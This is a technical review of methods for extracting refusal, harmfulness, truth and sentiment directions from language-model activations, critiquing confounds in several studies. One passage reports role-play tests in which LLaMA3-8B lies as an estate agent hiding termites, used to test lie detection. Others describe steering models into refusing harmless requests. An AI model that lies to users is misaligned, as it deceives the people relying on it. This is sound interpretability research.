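Using a principal component could matter even more. Standard software subtracts the average before it looks for the line of greatest variation. When the inputs are pair differences, this removes what the pairs have in common, which is what a difference of means keeps. A second experiment in the same post may have had this problem. The researcher computed a new direction from 20 pairs, each with a harmful and a neutral command, so that sentence form could not differ within a pair. In the same analysis of variance, sentence form still scored 0.613 and content only 0.006. The researcher concluded that sentence form dominates these activation spaces. But a difference of means always gives the harmful side of its own training pairs a higher average score, so a content effect near zero suggests that the component had lost the shared difference.

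This result can also arise in a second way, which would affect a difference of means too. Matched pairs keep sentence form out of the direction, but changes in form can still move a text's score along it. Suppose the vector for sentence form is ten times as long as the vector for harm and has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Changing a statement into a command then moves the score along the harm direction three times as far as changing neutral content into harmful content. Researchers should therefore test a direction on texts that vary in form, even if it came from well-balanced prompts.

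### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests because they can't do what the user asks or don't have enough information. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal from four benchmarks. Some categories cover safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that lack a needed detail, have no determinate answer, call for abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. The last category is benign requests that only sound dangerous. They used 32 prompts on each side of the contrast and tested the chat models Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

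In Gemma, the cosines between categories varied widely, with about a third of the 55 pairs between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine of 0.92, while one general safety direction had a cosine of only 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests. Directions from separate samples of the same category had cosines of at least 0.95, so sampling doesn't explain the differences between categories. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions.

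The middle values should be compared with a baseline of 0.5 rather than zero, because ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts. If $\bar a_0$ is the average for that pool and $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_2$ are the averages for two categories, their directions are $\bar a_1-\bar a_0$ and $\bar a_2-\bar a_0$. When the three averages are equally far from each other, the two categories are no more alike than either is to the benign prompts. The averages then form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions have a cosine of 0.5. A cosine of 0.92 is still strong evidence of something shared, but values of 0.4 to 0.6 are about what unrelated categories would produce, and 0.13 means that the two categories are further from each other than from the benign pool.

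Despite these differences, steering with any of the directions had much the same effect. At the highest strength, 100, Gemma refused at least 92% of the test prompts, harmful and benign alike, whichever direction the researchers added. The results were similar partly because refusal rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences. But at a strength of 60, the share of benign prompts refused ranged from 47% with the direction for incomplete requests to 100% with several of the safety directions. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions can still be told apart at moderate strength.

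The directions differed more in the reasons the models gave for refusing. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma cite its own limitations in every refusal. In Llama and Qwen, the direction for the same category most often produced refusals that cited safety.

Topic could explain some of the geometry, so Joad and colleagues had a language model label each prompt's topic. Every refusal category covered many topics, and no topic made up more than 12% of all the prompts. This rules out the simplest explanation, that each category has a single topic. Topic can still affect the directions, though, because a mean difference depends on the proportion of each topic, and these proportions varied between categories.

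They also had a language model rewrite prompts in six ways, each keeping the subject but inviting a different kind of refusal, and steered Gemma with the resulting directions. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three changes towards safety raised the number of safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could easily be due to chance, and the other two did not increase the intended kind of refusal. The increase from 6 to 26 is good evidence that something besides topic affects the direction, but the results do not support the researchers' stronger claim that the directions primarily reflect the reason for refusing.

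### Refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, matched prompts much more closely to compare two reasons for refusing. In one example, a user asks for the phone number of a character in an invented novel, which the model cannot know. In the safety version, the user asks for the number of a private individual in their apartment building. Each prompt has an answerable control with nearly the same wording. The user asks for the Library of Congress's number in the first control and the building management office's number in the second.

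Language models helped write and check 600 candidate pairs on 20 topics, and 269 complete quadruples passed the automatic checks. Son and colleagues kept only the 213 for which all six of their models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. The six models were chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, plus a copy of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

They subtracted each control from its refusal prompt and averaged the differences, which gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions agreed best, their cosine was between 0.699 and 0.794, depending on the model. This is stronger evidence of a shared component than a similar cosine between two of Joad and colleagues' categories would be, because each direction has its own control set, which avoids the equilateral-triangle effect. Choosing the best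 layer raises the cosine somewhat. The cosine was 0.72 and 0.78 in two newer models, and 0.76 in one of them on a separate set of 125 matched examples.

Son and colleagues also ran a control for shared templates, since the knowledge and safety prompts have similar wording. They compared the raw activations of the two refusal prompts with each other, then did the same for the two controls. They reasoned that if templates alone made the refusal prompts similar, the controls should be at least as similar. The controls were more similar at every layer of every model (0.938 against 0.898 in Llama), yet Son and colleagues took this to rule out templates as the explanation. By their own reasoning, the result supports that explanation. Subtracting the control's activations from the refusal prompt's is what protects against template effects, because the two prompts share a template and its effect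 largely cancels.

Subtraction cannot remove anything the edits have in common. The instructions for writing the controls favoured public institutions and official contacts on both the knowledge and safety sides. The edits from control to refusal prompt therefore often replaced a well-known institution with an obscure or private person, whatever the reason for refusing. This shared replacement may account for some of the 0.70 to 0.79. A fair test would include pairs that make the same replacement but in which both prompts are answerable, such as a question about a government department and one about a minor historical figure.

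The two kinds of refusal were also less interchangeable than one would expect from the cosine. Son and colleagues trained a classifier to separate safety refusals from their controls, and it classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where chance is 50%. The researchers think safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals have a larger component of their own. But the knowledge prompts may contain an easier cue that the safety prompts lack, such as an invented name, and a classifier trained on them could rely on it. The right threshold between the classes could also differ between the two kinds of prompt, which would lower accuracy even if the classifier still ranked the prompts well. Reporting the AUROC would separate these possibilities.

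### What translation changes

Translating the prompts is another kind of control. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 other languages, creating the PolyRefuse dataset. Within each model, the harmful-minus-harmless directions from different languages were roughly parallel, although harmful and harmless prompts were often less well separated in languages other than English.

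Translating the prompts changes their words, script and tokenization, so parallel directions across languages show that the direction does not depend on particular English words or spellings. But translation preserves each request's subject, whether it is a command or a question, and roughly how long it is compared with the others. If the English harmful set contains more requests about hacking than the harmless set, the Korean one will too, so a direction for topic would presumably also be parallel across languages.

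Wang and colleagues did add one safeguard. In each language, they removed harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse. They measured this from the probabilities $p_t$ of the first token of the reply, using a list $R$ of tokens that typically open a refusal in that language:

$$\text{refusal score}=\log\sum_{t\in R}p_t-\log\sum_{t\notin R}p_t.$$

The score is positive when the model assigns more than half of the probability to refusal openings. Filtering makes the positive set correspond more closely to refusal, but the remaining requests can differ between languages.

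Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one, but the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged substantially, and the model refused far less often in those three languages. Ivanova also used a silhouette score to measure how well the harmful and harmless activations separated. The score is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for tight groups that are far apart. It was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian and between 0.046 and 0.085 in the other three languages.

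This pattern fits the idea that the direction tracks refusal, because the direction changed in the languages where refusal was rare even though the requests stayed the same. However, Qwen may understand Bashkir and Tajik poorly, in which case it would represent the topics poorly too. Testing a language that a model understands well but rarely refuses in would help separate the two explanations.

### A design that separates the contrasts

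A better set of prompts starts with minimal pairs, in which the harmful and harmless versions share a template and differ in as few words as possible. Researchers should match the replaced words for length and rarity, since words like "ransomware" and "screensaver" differ in other ways besides harmfulness. They should also vary the edits so that no incidental change is common to the whole set.

The next step is to cross harm with sentence form. Each subject then has four prompts: a harmful command, a harmless command, a harmful question and a harmless question. Writing $\bar a$ for the average activation of each type, the harm direction is

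$$d_{\text{harm}}=\tfrac12\big[(\bar a_{\text{harmful command}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless command}})+(\bar a_{\text{harmful question}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless question}})\big].$$

Sentence form has equal weight on both sides, so it cancels. The same four averages also give a direction for form, by subtracting questions from commands. Reporting the cosine between the two bracketed differences, one for commands and one for questions, before averaging them is useful because a low value means that the direction for harm differs between the two forms and the average is a mixture. An analysis of variance on new prompts shows how much scores along the averaged harm direction depend on form.

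This produces a direction for harmful requests. A direction for refusing requires labelling prompts by whether each model refuses them, and ideally also by whether they are harmful, as in Joad and colleagues' four groups. The refusal direction is then the average of HR − HA (refused minus accepted harmful prompts) and BR − BA (the same difference for benign prompts), again after checking that the two agree. In Joad and colleagues' results the two differences did not agree, and averaging them would have hidden this.

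To get the labels, a researcher generates each model's reply to every prompt and classifies it. Joad and colleagues compared two automatic methods with three human annotators on 450 replies. Of the replies the humans agreed on, a trained classifier called WildGuard matched their label on 96.3%, and searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" matched it on 90.0%. The humans disagreed on about 11% of replies, including ones that asked for more detail or gave partial help after a disclaimer. Leaving such replies out is safer than forcing each into one of two classes.

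Borderline prompts are the most useful for this purpose because models sometimes refuse harmless ones and answer harmful ones. Such cases are scarce, however. The labelled XSTest replies that Joad and colleagues used included 161 refusals of harmful requests and 194 answers to benign ones, but only 32 refusals of benign requests and 32 answers to harmful ones. Large pools of borderline requests are therefore needed, and the refused and answered prompts in them still have to be matched for topic and form.

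The main drawback is that models differ in which requests they refuse. If Llama refuses a request that Qwen answers, the request goes in Llama's positive set and Qwen's negative set. The two directions then come from different positive and negative sets, so low agreement between them could be due to the prompts alone.

Keeping only the prompts on which every model behaves alike makes the classes identical across models again. Son and colleagues did this, going from 269 quadruples to 213. Their prompts were designed to be clear-cut, but if six models each followed the intended label on 90% of borderline prompts, independently of each other, only 53% of the prompts would remain. Most of those would be prompts that everyone considers clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so the harm and behaviour labels would again coincide. Researchers can compute each model's direction twice, once from the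 common prompts and once from the model's own labels, and report what share of the prompts have the same label in both models. If two models' directions agree closely when computed from the common prompts but not from their own labels, the models may share a representation of harm or topic but represent refusal differently.

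## Choosing contrast prompts for truth and sentiment

Two models can share both the prompts and the labels in a truth or sentiment dataset, because the label of a sentence such as "Paris is in France" doesn't depend on the model. Refusal labels can differ between models, since models differ in which requests they refuse. Truth and sentiment datasets can still contain confounds, which researchers usually look for by computing a direction from one dataset and testing it on another that expresses the same concept in different sentences.

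### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets with such tests in mind. They defined truth narrowly as the correctness of a factual statement, which leaves out correct answers to questions, sincere opinions and obedience to instructions. Each of their main datasets covers one topic with one template, so its true and false statements differ only in which names, words or numbers they combine. The city set has 1,496 statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and other sets cover the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons between numbers.

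They also controlled for the last word of each statement by drawing the countries in false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. If they had picked countries from a list with equal probability, statements ending in "China" would have been true unusually often, because China has so many large cities. For compound statements, which claim that two things are both the case, they made each part true independently with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so that half of the compounds are true.

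Some directions transferred well. In the 13B and 70B LLaMA-2 models, directions from number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words, whichever method produced the directions. A shared topic cannot explain this result, because comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" share almost no vocabulary with the statements about Spanish words.

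Other pairs of datasets did not match. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a direction from one set would have labelled the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated along a common direction. For statements about cities and their negations, the two directions were roughly perpendicular in one of the middle layers of the 13-billion-parameter model.

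### Truth, affirmation and likely text

Four sentences about Paris show what can go wrong.

| Statement | True? | Form | Is the country the right one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | affirmative | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | affirmative | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | negated | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | negated | no |

If every pair in a dataset follows the pattern of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", all the true statements are affirmative and all the false ones are negated. The difference of means will then include the model's vector for affirmation, and possibly little else, because the word "not" is a more obvious feature of the text than the statement's truth.

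Contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Japan" removes that confound, because both statements are affirmative. But the true statement is also the more likely text, and the two names in it are more closely associated. Negation separates truth from likelihood and association. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still gives France as the most probable country, although this makes the statement false.

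Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of their statements and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. If a researcher uses only affirmative statements, the truth labels therefore separate likely from unlikely text almost as well as they separate true from false statements.

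To test this confound, they made a dataset of generated passages that contain no factual claims and end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Directions from these passages classified the Spanish statements well, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. The models must therefore represent something about truth besides likelihood.

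In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, steering with the difference of means from likely and unlikely text worked almost as well as steering with the one from city statements. They scored 0.70 and 0.77 on the scale from Section 1, where 1 is complete success, and adding negated city statements raised the second score to 0.85. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the likely-text direction scored higher than the one from affirmative city statements, 0.68 to 0.58, although it was much weaker at making true statements look false. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likely-text direction did well because they steered on statements about Spanish words, where truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95. If so, a high score on that test is weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

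Adding opposite statements does not always help, either. Training on "smaller than" as well as "larger than" statements made directions more accurate on other datasets, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it cut the steering score of the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

### Two directions instead of one

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) tried to explain why truth directions fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann had based a general criticism on this failure. They found that a classifier Azaria and Mitchell had trained on activations for affirmative statements did not work on negated ones, and concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

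Bürger and colleagues replied that the activations contain two directions, and that a classifier trained on affirmative statements finds a mixture of them. They approximate the activation for a statement on topic $i$ as

$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements, but negation reverses it, so among negated statements the false ones score higher along it.

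By this formula, the difference of means is $2(t_G+t_P)$ with only affirmative statements and $2(t_G-t_P)$ with only negated ones. With equal numbers of both, $t_P$ cancels and leaves $2t_G$, so a balanced set of prompts recovers the general direction.

How badly an unbalanced set fails depends on the relative lengths of the two vectors. The following table assumes that they are perpendicular and that $t_G$ has length 1.

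| Length of $t_P$ | Cosine between affirmative and negated directions | Cosine between affirmative direction and $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

This fits what Marks and Tegmark observed across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. The directions separating true from false statements in the cities and negated cities datasets were opposite in the early layers, then perpendicular, and finally the same. The formula gives this sequence if $t_P$ dominates at first and $t_G$ dominates later.

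It also shows how affirmative statements could mislead someone comparing two models. Suppose $t_P$ has length 2 in both models and corresponds perfectly between them, while their general truth directions are unrelated. After a perfect mapping between the two spaces, the directions from affirmative statements would have a cosine of 0.8, while those from balanced prompts would have a cosine of 0.

Bürger and colleagues tested the idea on six topics, with an affirmative and a negated version of each. They estimated the two directions in a chat version of LLaMA3-8B from all topics but one and tested them on the one left out. The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1, whether or not the statements were negated. The polarity-sensitive direction scored close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones, where it almost always ranked false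 statements above true ones.

They then looked for further truth directions by adding German translations and statements joined with "and" or "or". Two dimensions still accounted for most of the variation related to truth, but they cover only about 10% of the variance in the original activations, before averaging and removing differences between topics.

When the researchers removed both directions from the activations, another direction could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Each topic therefore seems to have its own features that correlate with truth. A difference of means from a single topic would include that topic's features, which is a good reason to mix topics in equal numbers.

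$t_P$ may not represent truth, although it is called a "polarity-sensitive truth direction". In the Paris table, the product $\tau p$ is +1 for the two statements that mention France and −1 for the two that mention Japan. For simple statements like these, $t_P$ is therefore indistinguishable from a direction for whether two names belong together. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature like this, "close association". If $t_P$ is that feature, it has nothing to do with truth, and a classifier trained on affirmative statements fails for the reason that Levinstein and Herrmann gave.

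Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in five other models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, and took this as support for the idea that representations are converging. The similarity is a shared pattern in which one direction ($t_G$) is unaffected by negation and another ($t_P$) reverses with it. Because all the models were tested with the same statements and labels, and $t_P$ recurred as reliably as $t_G$, recurrence across models does not by itself show that a direction represents truth.

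Their reply to Levinstein and Herrmann is convincing about negation, but it doesn't answer a broader version of the criticism. All of their simple statements are uncontroversial, so the true ones are also the ones that most people believe. Adding negations doesn't separate truth from common belief, because a statement like "Paris is not in Japan" is both true and commonly believed. To separate them, a dataset needs false statements that many people believe and true statements that many people would doubt.

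### Other kinds of truth claim

A truth direction computed from simple factual statements may not apply when the truth depends on a situation or when a speaker is lying. Bürger and colleagues tested this on LLaMA3-8B with 26 role-play scenarios, each of which had one version that rewards lying and one that does not. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent, and a buyer asks about insects. The house has no infestation in one version and hidden termites in the other. Of the 208 replies they collected, they used the 49 that were clearly lies and the 55 that were clearly truthful.

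| Method | Accuracy on unseen topics | Accuracy on role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Method of Bürger and colleagues | 93.9% | 93.8% |

All three methods used only the simple statements for training. The difference of means lost little accuracy on role-play, while logistic regression lost a lot and its accuracy varied widely between training samples. The paper's own method combines $t_G$ with a direction for negation, so it can apply different thresholds to affirmative and negated statements.

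In the role-play test, the estate agent denies any problem in almost the same words in both versions, so the wording reveals little about whether the reply is a lie. However, the scenario for the lie also mentions termites and a sales target, and these details could affect the activation in ways that help or hinder the classifier. The test also excluded half of the replies, many of them ambiguous and so presumably harder to classify.

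Later work on truth has often used other kinds of text. Sadeghi and Becker took their truth labels from TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with true and false answers and includes many popular misconceptions. This dataset is closer to what is needed to separate truth from common belief, but it is question answering, which Marks and Tegmark deliberately left out of their definition. As Section 2 described, the plain difference of means did little better than chance on these answers in Gemma, although other directions separated them well.

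Scherbakov and colleagues included "truthfulness versus lying" among their story contrasts. This contrast concerns whether a character is honest. A sentence reporting that someone lied can be accurate within the story, so this contrast and the city statements could produce quite different directions under the same name. The contrast was also among the slowest 5% of the 1,036 pairs to settle on a stable direction in all three models. The wording of the stories may be part of the reason, since a classifier that used only words separated truthful from lying stories with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with a median of 0.99 for all the pairs.

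Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one possible explanation for why a model would represent truth across different subjects. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. In such data, recognising that a passage has been accurate so far helps a model predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts in a few steps. Over a much longer period, it learned to separate true from false statements along a line, and its predictions improved. The researchers also report experiments with pretrained language models that support this pattern.

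If real models learn truth in this way, separately trained models should also develop truth directions, since they are trained on similar text. But the toy model learned which statements tend to appear together, so a widespread error that usually appears in otherwise accurate text might end up on the "true" side. Bürger and colleagues also warn that other kinds of statement could reveal further structure, which might differ between models.

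### Sentiment in film reviews

Sentiment has a different weakness because people express it largely through particular words. In the template that Tigges and colleagues used, a positive and a negative review differ only in an adjective and a verb, which controls topic, length and grammar almost perfectly. However, the difference of means at the adjective is then a difference between two lists of adjectives, so it includes anything besides sentiment that distinguishes the lists.

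They kept 30 of their 85 adjectives for testing, which guards against a direction that works only for the words used to compute it. In the smallest GPT-2, the directions from the different extraction methods had cosines of at least 0.73 with one another, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.02 with any of them. To check the directions on ordinary text, they selected words in web pages that had extreme scores along each direction and had GPT-4 classify each word as positive or negative in context. GPT-4's classifications matched the difference-of-means direction 80% of the time.

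Negation caused less trouble for sentiment than it does for truth. The researchers wrote 27 examples in which a negation reverses the sentiment of a word, such as "You never fail". In 89% of them, the word's score along the difference-of-means direction switched between positive and negative from the first layer of GPT-2 to the tenth. The later layers thus seem to take account of the negation, and the direction captures this even though it came from reviews without negations. The 89% figure is rough because there were only 27 examples.

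Tigges and colleagues tested the directions on real reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of single-sentence film reviews in which people rated every phrase. They paired positive phrases with negative phrases that had the same number of tokens. While the model processed one phrase, they replaced the activation's component along the sentiment direction with its value from the other phrase. The score is the share of the difference between the two outputs that this replacement reproduced. They ran the same test on template reviews and reported the best layer in each case.

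| Direction (Pythia-1.4B) | Effect on template reviews | Effect on real film phrases | Outputs reversed, template | Outputs reversed, real phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 74% | 28% | 82% | 17% |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 31% | 86% | 17% |
| Trained to change the output | 110% | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.6% |

The direction from the template affects real phrases far more than a random direction does, so it captures something that real reviews also contain. But its effect on real phrases is little more than a third of its effect on the template. A change of topic cannot explain the drop, because both sets of texts are about films. Real reviewers praise and complain in many ways that involve no simple adjective, and a direction computed from a list of adjectives may miss most of them. The effect shrank for every method, including the one that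 trained a direction to change the output, so the choice of texts matters more here than the choice of method.

### Reviews, messages and events

Other studies have used quite different texts for the same concept, and each set brings its own topic and style.

| Texts | Contrast | What the two sides have in common | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template film reviews | positive or negative adjective and verb | all other words | rarity and other meanings of the chosen words |
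| Yelp reviews | positive or negative rating | customers judging a business | length, type of business, accounts of bad service |
| Amazon reviews | five stars or one | mix of product categories, similar length | faults, refunds, emphatic style |
| Everyday messages | pleased or annoyed | topic of the message | sentence length, habits of the writer |
| Event descriptions | good or bad outcome | event, tone and intended reader | what actually happened |

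These contrasts concern different things. A review gives a verdict on a product or film. The messages, from the study by Said and colleagues, show the writer's mood. In the event descriptions, from *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, the outcome itself is good or bad. In one event, a restaurant changes a booking, and in the negative version its message is confusing and customers wait longer. A direction from such pairs could reflect how clear the communication is as well as sentiment, although using many different events should average out most of these details.

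The event study tests the effect of style most carefully. For 221 events, GPT-4o wrote a positive and a negative description in each of four tones, such as formal and casual, and for each of four kinds of reader, such as specialists and children. The researchers computed one sentiment direction from 155 of the events and compared it with the average positive-minus-negative difference for 33 other events. Across Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the median cosines were between 0.953 and 0.975.

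That agreement is very high, but it mostly concerns new events, because the training and test texts both included all eight styles. The experiment does not show how well a direction from formal texts would match one from casual texts. Style seems to matter. The shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference between a typical pair. After removing that direction, the researchers could still identify the tone or the reader from the remainder better than chance. A researcher who used only formal descriptions would presumably include part of this remainder in the "sentiment" direction.

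Said and colleagues compared sources of text more directly. In Hausa and Yoruba, they computed sentiment directions from messages by local authors and from translations of English messages that other people had written on the same list of topics. Within the same model and layer, the median cosine between the two directions was only 0.34 for human translations and 0.40 for machine translations.

Noise accounts for some of this gap. The split-half agreement of each direction limits the cosine we can expect between two of them (Section 2). If the translations were as reliable as the original messages, two estimates of the same underlying direction would have a cosine of about 0.74 to 0.86 in Hausa and 0.18 to 0.57 in Yoruba. The median of 0.34, which covers both languages, is low for Hausa but within the expected range for Yoruba, so these figures do not establish how much the source of the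 text matters.

### Five-star and one-star reviews

Scherbakov and colleagues compared sentiment in stories and product reviews, which have even less in common. They found that a single axis accounts for almost a quarter of the total squared length of their 1,036 story vectors. Collaboration and earning trust lie at one end, and exploitation lies towards the other. They named this axis "valence", meaning how good or bad something is, and used the reviews to check whether the name fit.

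The check used Amazon reviews from ten product categories, with 100 reviews for each combination of category and star rating (one, two, four or five stars). All the reviews were 308 to 338 tokens long, which removes length as a confound. Subtracting the average activation for one-star reviews from the average for five-star reviews gave a direction that separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.978. But in the middle layers, this direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the average of the 1,036 story vectors, which closely follows the valence line.

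The two numbers are compatible because the AUROC measures how well the review direction separates reviews, while the cosine measures how similar that direction is to the average story vector. A direction can separate reviews very well using signs of how satisfied a reviewer is that are particular to reviews, such as mentions of refunds and broken parts. These would have no counterpart in stories about trust and betrayal.

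We can estimate how well the average story vector would separate the reviews. If the scores are bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.978 means the two groups' averages are about 2.85 standard deviations apart along the review direction. Along another direction, the gap between the averages is multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. With a cosine of 0.3 and the same spread in every direction, the gap would be 0.86 standard deviations and the AUROC about 0.73, which is well above chance but far below 0.978. The true figure could be higher or lower because activations spread much more in some directions than in others.

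Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that a direction from the stories also separates reviews by sentiment. That is plausible, but the AUROC they report is for the review direction, so their evidence is the cosine of 0.3 between the two directions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but directions for different concepts can be more similar than that. The vector for warmth against coldness, for instance, had a median cosine of 0.16 with the other story vectors. Compared with that, 0.3 suggests a real but modest relationship.

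A cosine of 0.3 between the review direction and the average story vector does not mean that only 30% of the review direction is sentiment. Their cosine would be 0.3 if each had a cosine of 0.55 with a common sentiment vector and they shared nothing else. Or one could be almost pure sentiment and the other mostly something else. The average over 1,036 contrasts is also an odd choice for comparison, because most of them concern honesty, safety, reasoning and other subjects. The 13 pairs of opposite emotions in the same collection would be a closer match.

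The researchers don't mention using held-out reviews to calculate the AUROC of 0.978, so it may be slightly too high. The bias is probably small, because with 1,000 reviews per rating, each review has little influence on the average. The other two ratings provide a cleaner test because they weren't used to compute the direction. All four ratings fell in the right order along the direction at every layer.

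Directions computed from different subsets of the stories also classified accurately despite differing from each other. Two models wrote the stories, covering the same concepts, languages and genres. A direction from one writer's stories classified the other writer's stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.993, although the median cosine between the directions from the two sets of stories was about 0.87. Changing the writer therefore altered the direction slightly without visibly affecting classification.

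### Which concept survives a change of dataset better

On this evidence, truth directions transfer to new text better than sentiment directions, provided that the truth prompts include negated statements. A plain difference of means from such prompts correctly classified 92% of statements on new topics and 90% of role-played replies. In the closest comparable test for sentiment, the direction's effect fell from 74% on template reviews to 28% on real film phrases. Comparisons between dissimilar sentiment texts also gave cosines of only 0.3 to 0.4.

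This ranking is provisional because the two sets of results use different measures. The truth results are mostly classification accuracies, which can stay high even when the direction has changed a great deal, as happened with the story data. Sentiment might look just as robust if researchers had reported accuracy for the same changes of dataset. The truth tests also used less varied text. Apart from the role-play, they used only short statements of undisputed fact, while the sentiment comparisons ranged from film phrases to product reviews and stories. Sadeghi and Becker used the same measure for both concepts on TruthfulQA and Yelp, and the difference of means in Gemma was almost equally poor for truth and sentiment. A later section covers their tests of both concepts between models.

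If the contrast prompts included no negated statements, the order would probably reverse. A truth direction computed only from affirmative statements fails on negated ones, whereas the sentiment direction from film reviews handled most negations correctly even though it was computed without any.

Researchers can check this for their own prompts by computing each concept's direction from two unlike datasets in each model. The cosine between the two directions within one model is a baseline for the cosine between models. If sentiment directions from product reviews and from stories have a cosine of only 0.3 within Qwen, but the product-review directions of Qwen and Llama have a cosine of 0.9 after mapping, then much of the similarity between the models is probably specific to product reviews.

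## Choosing the token position and the layer

After choosing the prompts, a researcher has to choose the token position and layer at which to read the activations, and this choice can change which concept the direction represents. Most studies read the last token at a layer near the middle of the model. However, the last token differs between models, and the middle layers of two models may not do the same processing.

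### What each position can contain

Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the last token of a request is the earliest position whose activation can reflect the whole request. That activation also reflects the token itself, which could be a full stop, a question mark or the last piece of a word such as "ransomware".

The template tokens after the request are the same for every prompt, so their identity cancels when we subtract one average from the other. The remaining difference contains information that attention has carried forward from the request and whatever the model has computed for its reply. The model predicts the first token of the reply from the activation at the last template token, so in a late layer, a direction from this position may mostly distinguish replies that open with "I can't" from replies that open with "Sure".

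An average over token activations reflects every part of the text, including its vocabulary and topic, and can also depend on length. If a single adjective expressed a review's sentiment and affected no other token's activation, averaging would divide its effect by 20 in a 20-token review and by 40 in a 40-token one. The real loss is smaller because attention carries sentiment forward to later tokens.

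The three chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* show how much templates differ.

| Model | What follows the request | Last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | a tag that closes the instruction | the end of that tag |
| Llama 3 | an end-of-turn marker and a header naming the assistant | a line break |
| Qwen2 | an end-of-turn marker and the opening of the assistant's turn | the word "assistant" |

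The second-to-last token closes a header in Llama 3 but opens the assistant's turn in Qwen2, so counting back from the end doesn't give equivalent positions in the two models. The last token also depends on whether a study uses a chat template. It is part of a review or an answer in Sadeghi and Becker, who gave their models plain text, and part of the template in Kim and Han, who applied each model's chat template.

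It is safer to define a position by its role, such as the last token of the request or the last token before the reply. Even then, two models may split the final word differently. When collecting paired activations to map one model's space to another's, Sadeghi and Becker cut sentences at word boundaries so that the last token would fall on the same word in every model.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

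For refusal, the position can determine which concept a researcher finds. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that a model refused (HR) and of benign requests that it answered (BA). This gave two centres at each layer and position. They then scored other requests by which centre they were closer to:

$$s(x)=\cos\big(a(x),\bar a_{HR}\big)-\cos\big(a(x),\bar a_{BA}\big).$$

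The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answered and benign ones that it refused. If a position represents harmfulness, the answered harmful requests should score above zero and the refused benign ones below zero. If it represents refusal, the signs should be reversed.

At the last token of the request, the average scores followed harmfulness in all three models. At the last template token, they followed refusal, from the early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only from later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tried the two tokens before the end of the request and the other template tokens. The last token of the request was the only position where the scores, averaged over layers 9 to 20, sorted both groups by harmfulness in all three models.

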